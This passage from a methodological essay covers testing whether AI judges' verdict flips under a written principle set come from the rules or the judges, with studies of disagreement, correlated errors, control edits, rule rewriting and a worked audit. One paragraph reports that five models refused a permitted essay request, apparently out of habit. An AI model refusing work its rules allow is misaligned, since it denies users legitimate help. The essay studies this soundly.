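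Since the rules hadn't changed, this suggests that some of the disagreement came from how the models applied them. But a drafter could add the instruction to the principle set and call it a repair to the text. The models may also have agreed on the wrong reading, because a panel told to read every rule narrowly could agree on a verdict the drafters never intended.

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, compared disagreement between models with each model's own inconsistency. They used short principles, such as a preference for answers with bullet points, that models had inferred from people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers. Six models applied the same principles to new pairs. When two models both judged that a principle applied, they agreed about which answer it favoured roughly 73% of the time, while a single model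 repeating the task agreed with itself about 81% of the time.

The models disagreed with each other 27% of the time and with themselves 19% of the time, so about 70% of the disagreement between models would be expected from their own noise. The remaining 8 percentage points still matter because, by the formula for the excess flip rate, they correspond to a typical gap of about 28 percentage points between two models' verdict probabilities.

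Clifford and colleagues also kept the principles fixed and changed how to combine them. In one method, a model read the whole list and chose an answer; in the other, it applied each principle separately and the majority won. The two methods chose the same answer 73% of the time, which rose to 78% after the researchers improved the principles. A list that doesn't rank its principles leaves the combining method to whoever applies it, so some of the disagreement is text-silent. The researchers didn't subtract the noise in the final choices, so the combining method probably accounts for less than the full 27% initial disagreement.

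### Disagreement as a sign of faulty rules

If models disagree most where rules are unclear, drafters could use disagreement to find bad rules. A large stress test by Zhang and colleagues supports this. They collected answers from twelve models to more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, and scored from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each value. The models diverged substantially in over 70,000 scenarios.

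The researchers then checked whether five OpenAI models had followed OpenAI's Model Spec. The judges were Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which was also one of the five models tested. A response failed if most of the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous. All five responses failed in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and in 5.1% of those where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, 4.6 times as often. The rate was 0.7% in the scenarios with the least disagreement and 9.7% in those with the most, a factor of more than 13. The often-quoted "5 to 13 times" refers to cases where all five responses failed, not to violations in general.

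Zhang and colleagues argue that when five models give very different answers and none complies with the rules, the rules may allow no acceptable answer. This seems right in some examples they found, such as a request for risky information with a possible research use. There, the instruction to assume good intentions conflicts with the safety restrictions, and each response breaks one or the other.

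Harder requests could produce much of this pattern even if the rules had no faults. At least one of the five models failed in 82% of the high-disagreement scenarios, compared with 24% of the random ones. When each model fails more often, all five will also fail together more often. In their summary, the researchers say they cannot conclude that gaps in the specification alone cause the differences, since models also differ in their training.

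The three judges also disagreed about the Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet found problems in 48% of responses, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each found them in about 36%. Claude and o3 agreed on 67.5% of responses, compared with about 51% expected by chance given how often each found problems. In the scenarios with the most disagreement, counting a response as a failure if any judge objected would raise the joint failure rate from 9.7% to 49.4%.

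The researchers read examples of these splits and attributed most of them to different interpretations rather than oversights. In one, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 accepted the response because it contained no false statements. Claude objected that leaving out established theories sacrificed factual accuracy. An example like this is useful to drafters because it shows that the text doesn't specify whether an omission can violate a rule about accuracy.

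Disagreement therefore helps find passages worth reading, but it doesn't reliably show what is wrong with them. Even in the group with the most disagreement, about 90% of scenarios had at least one response that passed.

Weak models can also disagree over a clear rule. In the study by Clifford and colleagues, pairs of models that included GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest of the six, agreed on 65–67% of verdicts for the original principles. The other pairs averaged 75%. A tester should first check each judge on clear cases. If a judge fails one, for example by revealing a secret about a surprise party, its disagreement about the accountant is weak evidence that the rules are unclear.

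### When judges share a mistake

Agreement between judges can also be misleading. Zhang and colleagues describe a request for an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. All five OpenAI models refused, although the Model Spec allows the assistant to present views from any part of the opinion spectrum. The researchers think this permission conflicts with the Spec's rules on factual accuracy, but the models' agreement alone wouldn't have revealed the conflict, because they could all have refused out of habit.

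*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often judges make the same mistakes when choosing the better of two answers. The formula used for repeated runs on one case, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), also gives the number of independent judges that n judges are equivalent to, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In the study's main panel of five small open models with two prompts each, the correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. More capable models had more correlated errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

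If two judges each have a 10% chance of wrongly flipping their verdict on the accountant, both will do so 1% of the time if their errors are independent, and 6% of the time if their errors have a correlation of 0.56. If three leading models all answer "tell" for the accountant, that may only be because they all associate accountants with risk to clients.

Choosing judges from different companies may not help much. On one set of comparisons, Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find that models made more similar errors when they shared a developer or base architecture, but also when they were more accurate.

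Adding five weaker open models to six leading ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. However, its majority verdict was slightly less accurate (91.5%) than that of the GPT, Claude and Grok panel (93.3%). A tester can include weaker judges to see whether a flip appears across very different models, but shouldn't give their votes equal weight without checking their accuracy. The correlations between judges come from judging answer quality, so they may differ when judges apply a set of principles. The tester can estimate them from a sample of cases with trusted answers.

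Models with very different designs can also share mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models with two typed decision models, which return probabilities instead of text. On one decision model's most confident errors, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its wrong answer, compared with the roughly 50% expected if errors were independent.

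In all seven sets of material graded on ordered scales, the model judges also agreed with one another more than with the human ratings. This may not be entirely the judges' fault, because the human raters used each benchmark's original instructions while the models read versions the researchers prepared. The two groups could have followed different conventions. Comparing people with models can show that a rule was misapplied only if both groups read the same rules.

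### Human readers and explicit voting rules

People are a useful reference because they are less likely to share the models' mistakes. The tester should give them the complete principle set and both versions of the case, and ask what the rules require. A reader who thinks Maya's friend should keep quiet may answer "keep" even when the bookkeeper sentence plainly points to "tell". Asking separately what the friend ought to do helps readers distinguish their own view from what the rules require.

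A small group can give a fairly strong answer when everyone agrees. If 12 randomly chosen readers all say the rules require "tell" for the accountant, the tester can be 95% confident that at least 78% of similar readers would agree. If the readers split evenly, or most say the rules don't decide, the flip is probably text-silent.

People often disagree about how to apply a vague policy. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) uses customer-service cases built around unclear parts of Amazon's returns policy, such as what counts as "unused condition". Two people marked which outcomes were plausible in ten of the cases and disagreed substantially. Each of the four AI models in the study agreed with itself more than with the others, which suggests that each interpreted the policy differently.

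Simulated people are cheaper than human readers but only a rough substitute. Dong and colleagues asked American adults to apply 20 campus speech policies to 20 real controversies, with 30 readers for each policy, and compared the results with those from language models playing people with different views. The human and simulated rankings of the policies by ambiguity had a correlation of 0.48. Asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was worked much worse. On a set of policies designed to sound clear but cause disagreement, or to sound ambiguous but produce agreement, the direct ratings put the policies in nearly the opposite order to DELTA's.

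Another possible reference is an explicit rule for combining smaller judgments. For the rule about confidences, the tester could ask the judge only whether Maya spoke in confidence and whether silence would expose someone to serious harm. A script would then return "tell" if the judge answers yes to the second question, and "keep" if it answers yes to only the first. If changing Maya's job changes the verdict, the tester can see which answer changed. With the bookkeeper sentence in the rules, the tester would have to add a third question about whether Maya looks after other people's money, which would make the sentence's effect easy to spot.

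But someone has to choose the combining rule. Clifford and colleagues tried a majority vote across principles and a rule that follows whichever applicable principle had been most accurate on earlier data. With the original principles, the two rules gave the same answer only 83% of the time. Neither would suit Maya's case, where a single exception for serious harm should outweigh any number of reasons for loyalty. If the text doesn't specify how its principles combine, a script that combines them adds a rule the drafters never wrote.

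Judging each rule separately can also change the verdicts. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave six models 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, all together and one at a time. They compared each model's verdict on the whole set with the verdict its separate answers implied, counting a violation of any rule as a violation of the set. In one case, an assistant told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and advised trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule on regulated advice, but none when given the whole set.

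These contradictions affected roughly 10–30% of scenarios with two rules and 40–80% with all 57. Some of that growth would occur by chance. If a judge had a 1% chance of wrongly finding a violation of each rule, 57 separate checks would produce at least one false violation 44% of the time. But chance doesn't explain why the models usually judged the same rule more leniently when they saw it among the others. The change was statistically significant for 65–79% of the rules, depending on the model, and was nearly always toward leniency.

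Liao and colleagues say the contradictions are hard to attribute to the judge or the rules alone, and they reduced the contradictions by changing either one. Reading rules together is sometimes correct, because one rule may limit another. In a flip test, every judge should get the rules in the same form, preferably the one the deployed system will use.

### Whether a text has a verdict without a reader

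All of this assumes that the tester can distinguish what the text requires from how a reader interprets it. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that. Even a clearly stated principle may leave open how broadly to read it, how to weigh it against other principles, and which features of a case matter. If every verdict involves interpretation, nobody can observe which verdict on the accountant follows from the text alone, and calling a flip "text-caused" might only mean that the tester agrees with the readers who flipped.

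*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who observed that rules of interpretation can reduce uncertainty but not eliminate it, because they also use general terms that need interpreting. Clifford and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their experiments and recommend evaluating a set of principles together with whatever applies it.

The best reply is that attribution needs only a stated group of competent readers, not a verdict independent of all readers. A flip is text-caused relative to that group if nearly all its members change their verdict when they apply the rules as instructed. The flip is application-caused if the judge changes its verdict but the group doesn't, and text-silent if the group divides or reports that the rules don't settle the case. American courts use a comparable standard when they strike down a criminal law because people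 of ordinary intelligence would have to guess at its meaning. Dong and colleagues likewise say that a DELTA score is meaningful only relative to the chosen readers and cases.

This makes the claim testable, but the choice of group can change the answer. Readers who follow the exact wording of the bookkeeper sentence will answer "tell" for Maya the accountant. Readers who know that the drafters wanted to protect clients may answer "keep", because no client is at risk. The flip is text-caused for the first group but not for the second. The five models that He and colleagues tested tended to read rules by their purpose, though how strongly they did so varied by model and rule. A panel of such models might correct the bad sentence without saying so, and the tester would not learn that a more literal reader would reveal Maya's secret.

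The tester should therefore choose readers who resemble whoever will apply the rules in practice, and describe them when reporting the result. The tester also has to check the readers' competence on cases other than those used to test the rules. If the tester excludes a reader as incompetent for answering "tell" about the accountant, the remaining readers will agree on "keep" whatever the rules say.

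## Changing the suspected rule and testing again

When every judge answers "tell" for Maya the accountant, the bookkeeper sentence may be the cause, or the judges may all associate accountants with risk to clients. Comparing judges can't separate these explanations, but deleting the sentence and asking again can. The judges should return to "keep" if the sentence caused the flip, and continue to answer "tell" if the association did.

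Editing the suspected rule is the strongest test of whether its wording caused a verdict flip, because the edit removes the suspected cause while the judges, cases and settings stay the same.

### Control edits

A deletion, like a perturbation, needs a control edit that changes about as much text in a similar place but has no bearing on the case. If the bookkeeper sentence is 20 words long, the control could delete a 20-word sentence about surprise parties. The tester runs the librarian and accountant versions under the original, edited and control texts. If the verdict on the accountant version returns to "keep" after both deletions, deleting the bookkeeper sentence has no special effect.

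Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, show why the control matters. They gave a typed decision model labelling tasks from published papers and used an automated search to improve its instructions. They suspected that some sentences in the improved instructions helped by stating conventions the original annotators followed but the label names left out. Deleting those sentences lowered the score by 1.3 points, but the drop was not statistically significant, and it did not differ significantly from the effect of deleting the same amount of other text.

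Adding the same sentences to the plain instructions raised the score by 2.5 points, with a 95% interval of 0.9 to 4.4. An addition can have a clearer effect than a deletion because the same point may appear twice in a long text. If the principle set also included a worked example in which a friend reveals a treasurer's secret, the verdict might still flip after the bookkeeper sentence was deleted, even though that sentence could cause the flip alone. A tester who suspects this can delete both passages together, or add the sentence to a principle set that doesn't produce the flip.

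Deleting a suspected rule can also show that it probably isn't the cause. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) found that emotional stories hardly affected models' decisions under written rules. Some of those rules declared personal narratives inadmissible, which could have explained the result. The researchers removed these clauses and separately varied where the story appeared in the request, collecting 10,473 valid responses from eight models. The stories still had little effect, so neither the clauses nor the placement alone is likely to explain the result.

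Random deletions can keep the tester from choosing a convenient control. *J-Miner* (2026) compares deleting the words that supposedly drive a classifier's decision with deleting the same number of random words from the same input. In a set of principles, deleting random sentences makes more sense, since deleting individual words would garble the rules.

If the real edit rewords a clause instead of deleting it, the control should reword another clause without changing its meaning. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) made control edits of this kind to scientific sentences. A model changed only the phrasing of each sentence and kept the length within a set tolerance. A model from another family then compared the original with the edited version, and the pair qualified only if the facts and the scope of the claim were the same.

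### Repairs that don't identify the cause

An edit can remove a flip that the text didn't cause. Suppose the principle set has no bookkeeper sentence and defines "serious harm" as death or injury, but one judge still answers "tell" for accountants. The drafters add that a person's job is irrelevant unless it puts someone in physical danger, and the judge returns to "keep". A faithful reader would have answered "keep" without the addition, so the original text didn't cause the flip. Deleting a suspected clause therefore gives better evidence about the cause than adding a clarification.

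The same difficulty arises with the contradictions that Liao and colleagues found between judges' verdicts on a whole rule set and their verdicts on its separate rules. Training one judge, Gemma-4-31B, to make these verdicts agree lowered its contradiction rate on held-out scenarios from 71% to 38%. The researchers then left the judge untrained and had a model rewrite the rules. Of 500 held-out scenarios, the two best rewrites removed the contradiction in 17.8% and 21.4%, and introduced one in about 4%. Noise alone would have removed and introduced contradictions about equally often, so the rewrites helped. But training also helped, so this doesn't show that the rules were the only cause.

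### Fresh runs and held-out cases

Because of regression to the mean, a flipped case will often look repaired when the tester reruns it, whatever the edit did. The tester should therefore rerun the old, edited and control texts together. Some edits have no effect. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) compared a model's answers to 20 held-out questions before and after participants revised its instructions. Four of the participants using the ordinary interface made revisions that changed none of the answers.

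Trying many revisions makes this worse. Suppose a drafter tests ten revisions, none of which has any effect, on the earlier set of 50 pairs, where noise alone causes about nine flips. The lowest count among the ten will be about five on average. The drafter will think the best revision nearly halved the flip rate, but a fresh set of runs will show about nine flips again.

Even with fresh runs, a revision may fit only the cases the drafters saw. For example, the drafters could replace the bookkeeper sentence with one that exempts accountants by name, which would protect Maya's secret but not a bank teller's. The final test needs new perturbations, such as changing the librarian to a bank teller or club treasurer, and new cases about other secrets. The drafters shouldn't see these until they have finished editing. If they look at the results and revise again, they need another unseen set.

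*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes a full cycle of revision at the technology company Cisco. The team writes a long definition, called a constitution, for each category of harmful content. Several models apply these definitions to real conversations, and an AI system traces each disagreement to a section of the text and drafts a change for a person to review. The team then tests the revised text on the same conversations, but keeps separate datasets for evaluation.

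On one of those datasets, revising the harassment constitution reduced the share of harassment it missed from 65% to 48% and the false alarm rate from 1.7% to 1.2%. The first version missed 26 cases, so the improvement is about seven more cases caught. This is encouraging but not very precise, especially as each model classified each conversation only once.

Berlin and Swanda argue that noise is unlikely to change their conclusions, because a model's variation between runs can't exceed the disagreement between models. This is correct for the average of two models, since their disagreement rate equals their average noise floor plus the squared gap between their probabilities. But if those probabilities are equal, all of the disagreement is noise, and it can still prompt edits. Their process turns every disagreement they investigate into a permanent ruling, and the harassment constitution is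 already over 300 lines long. Rerunning each disputed conversation ten times before editing would show which disagreements need a ruling.

Some disagreements came from a weak judge. GPT-5.4 Nano was the stricter judge in 93% of its disagreements with Claude Opus 4.6, often because it matched a harmful keyword and ignored the exclusions that followed. Adding exclusions is unlikely to help a judge that doesn't apply the existing ones.

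### Rewriting rules to reduce disagreement

He and colleagues automated the rewriting. They had one model, Qwen2.5-32B, apply each rule using the twelve interpretive methods they had adapted from law, which gave them twelve simulated interpreters. They again measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0.41 for an 11–1 split and 1 for an even split. In principle, the best rule is the one that minimizes

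(disagreement on the worst scenario) + λ × (penalty for undesirable changes)

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. In practice, they minimized average disagreement over a set of hard scenarios, and tried two ways of doing it.

In the first method, the researchers gave a smaller model a rule and three scenarios on which the interpreters had disagreed. The model proposed ten revisions, and the researchers kept the one that produced the least disagreement. They repeated this for up to ten rounds, stopping early if the improvement became negligible. The second method used reinforcement learning to train the smaller model to write better revisions, with the reward weighted 80% on agreement between the interpreters and 20% on closeness to the original wording.

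The researchers applied both methods to the five rules that had divided the interpreters most, then tested the revised rules on 5,000 held-out conversations. The table shows the revisions they selected, slightly shortened. All of them came from reinforcement learning.

| Original: the response must... | Revised: the response must... | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
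| respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | not contain anything that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| minimize overall threats to humanity | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| minimize long-term risks for humanity | prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

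These are large reductions. An entropy of 0.027 would result if one interpreter disagreed with the rest in about one conversation in fifteen and all agreed in the others. The conversations were new, but the same model and the same twelve methods guided the rewriting and judged the result, so the experiment doesn't show whether other models would agree as closely.

### Consistent but crude rules

Lower disagreement doesn't necessarily mean a better rule. Under "Keep every secret", the verdict would never flip when Maya changes jobs, but the rule would also protect the bookkeeper who was hiding her clients' losses.

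The revised rule on torture shows a milder version of this problem. Most conversations have nothing to do with torture, but under the original rule a literal reader could say that a banana bread recipe fails to "discourage and oppose" it, while a reader who considers the rule's purpose would find nothing wrong. Under the revision, both would agree that the recipe complies. That removes a pointless disagreement, but it also removes the duty to object when a user praises torture. The paper's discussion mistakenly says the revision added this duty. Entropy doesn't reflect the loss, because it measures how much the interpreters agree, not what they agree on.

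He and colleagues checked whether the revisions changed the rules' meaning. Seven people compared each revision with its original, and most found no substantial shift in any of the five selected revisions. The first method passed this check on only one of the five rules. It turned the rule about long-term risks into a requirement to include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Interpreters can easily agree on whether a response contains a song, but the rule no longer has much to do with humanity's future. The researchers observe that this method sometimes tailored rules to specific examples, which is the overfitting that flip tests are meant to detect.

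The cause may be that the smaller model saw individual scenarios and the selection rewarded only agreement. The reinforcement learning method also rewarded staying close to the original, but adding "not" to a rule reverses its meaning while barely changing its wording. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistency doesn't guarantee a match with the rule-maker's intent, and that people sometimes have good reasons to leave a rule ambiguous. *At the boundary* (Ho, Nyarko and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the journal issue that published the study, lists how to refine rules without settling for consistency as an open question.

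Models can also agree without being right when they rarely flag a category. Berlin and Swanda report that their constitutions reduced disagreement between models by up to 57 times. The largest reduction was for harassing intent, where disagreement fell from 22.9 to 0.4 per 1,000 conversations. But the harassment constitution tells models to flag a conversation only when every required element is unambiguously present. If two models each flag 0.1% of conversations, they can't disagree on more than 0.2%, even if they never flag the same one.

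To guard against crude rules, the tester should keep a set of cases whose right verdicts the drafters have already agreed on, including the cases that led to each clause. After the drafters delete the bookkeeper sentence, the verdict should still be that the friend tells the bookkeeper's clients, under the serious-harm exception. The verdict should also stay "tell" when Maya is changed to a bus driver.

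### An audit of four cases

Suppose a principle set contains the bookkeeper sentence and a tester has five judges. The tester runs each version of many cases once and picks four cases for closer study. The tester then discards those first verdicts and collects 20 new runs of each version of the four cases from every judge.

- **Case A:** A man confides that he is looking for a new job. The tester changes the weather.
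- **Case B:** A woman confides that she has stopped taking her blood pressure tablets. The tester changes the day of the week.
- **Case C:** Maya confides that she has fainted twice. The tester changes her from a librarian to an accountant.
- **Case D:** A man confides that he is seeing a therapist. The tester changes his hobby from chess to gardening.

The table shows the first judge's results. "Keep" counts as the permissive verdict because it lets the friend stay silent. The intervals use Newcombe's method, which suits small samples.

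| | "Keep" out of 20, original and changed | Noise floors | Single runs that differ | Excess, in points | Fall in "keep", in points (95% interval) | p-value, Fisher's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 and 18 | 10.0% and 18.9% | 14.0% | −0.5 | 5 (−15 to 26) | 1.00 |
| B | 12 and 8 | 50.5% and 50.5% | 52.0% | 1.5 | 20 (−10 to 46) | 0.34 |
| C | 19 and 4 | 10.0% and 33.7% | 77.0% | 55.2 | 75 (46 to 88) | 0.000002 |
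| D | 18 and 5 | 18.9% and 39.5% | 70.0% | 40.8 | 65 (35 to 81) | 0.00007 |

In **Case A**, the drafters have no reason to edit anything. The tester chose this case because its first two verdicts differed, but single runs of these versions differ about 14% of the time, as they would from noise alone. The tester also can't claim that the verdict is stable, because the interval includes a fall of up to 26 points.

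**Case B should be marked borderline.** The majority verdict changes from "keep" to "tell", but both versions are close to an even split and the evidence for a genuine flip is weak. A tester who compared only majority verdicts would still report one. If the probability of "keep" really fell from 0.6 to 0.4, the tester would need about 97 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting it. Those runs are worth doing only if someone needs to know whether the day of the week matters. They wouldn't settle whether stopping the tablets risks "serious harm", which is the question the drafters should answer.

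**Case C: revise the rule.** Three of the other judges also move from at least 18 "keep" verdicts for the librarian to 6 or fewer for the accountant. The fifth stays at 17 and notes in its reasoning that no client is at risk, so it may be reading the bookkeeper sentence by its purpose. The tester deletes that sentence and collects 20 new runs of each version. The first judge now answers "keep" 19 times for the librarian and 18 times for the accountant, and the other three judges that flipped recover too. When the tester instead deletes the sentence about surprise parties as a control, the first judge answers "keep" for the accountant only 5 times. The difference between 18 and 5 has a p-value of 0.00007, so deleting that particular sentence made the difference. The drafters should remove the bookkeeper sentence, provided the edited rules pass on the held-out cases and the ones with agreed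 verdicts.

**Case D: changing the judge or its instructions.** The other four judges answer "keep" at least 17 times on both versions. Rewording the rule without changing its meaning raises the first judge's "keep" count for the gardener from 5 to 17 (p = 0.0003). So the rule's content isn't the problem. The tester can replace this judge or give it the new wording, but should then rerun the other cases, because the new wording may cause flips there. If this judge is the model that will advise the public, replacing it only in the test would hide the problem.

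The p-values for C and D would be below the Bonferroni limit of 0.00025 even if the tester had screened 200 pairs to find these cases.

### What to report

Readers should be able to tell from the published report whether each decision was justified. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), an audit of models that score edited images, is a good example. It estimates noise separately for each judge, lists model versions and temperatures, and discloses that one provider didn't allow the temperature to be set. It also named an additional judge in advance for a replication and analysed that judge's results separately.

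Missing verdicts need particular care when flips are rare. Berlin and Swanda dropped conversations for which a model's output was unreadable. Under 1% of outputs from leading models were unreadable, but even half a percent, or 5 per 1,000, would be several times the rate of disagreement they report between some of those models.

A report of a flip test should include:

- the exact version of each judge, its temperature, top-p and reasoning settings, and the dates of the runs
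- the principle set, the judge's instructions, and the full text of every edit and control edit
- the number of cases, perturbations and runs, how the tester chose the cases, and which ones the drafters had not seen
- the number of revisions the drafters tried and the number of comparisons the tester made
- the noise floors of both versions for each judge, next to the observed and excess flip rates
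- the estimated verdict probabilities on both versions, and a 95% interval for each shift
- the number of refusals and unreadable answers on each version, and how the tester counted them
- the results for borderline cases in a separate table, with the rule used to classify them
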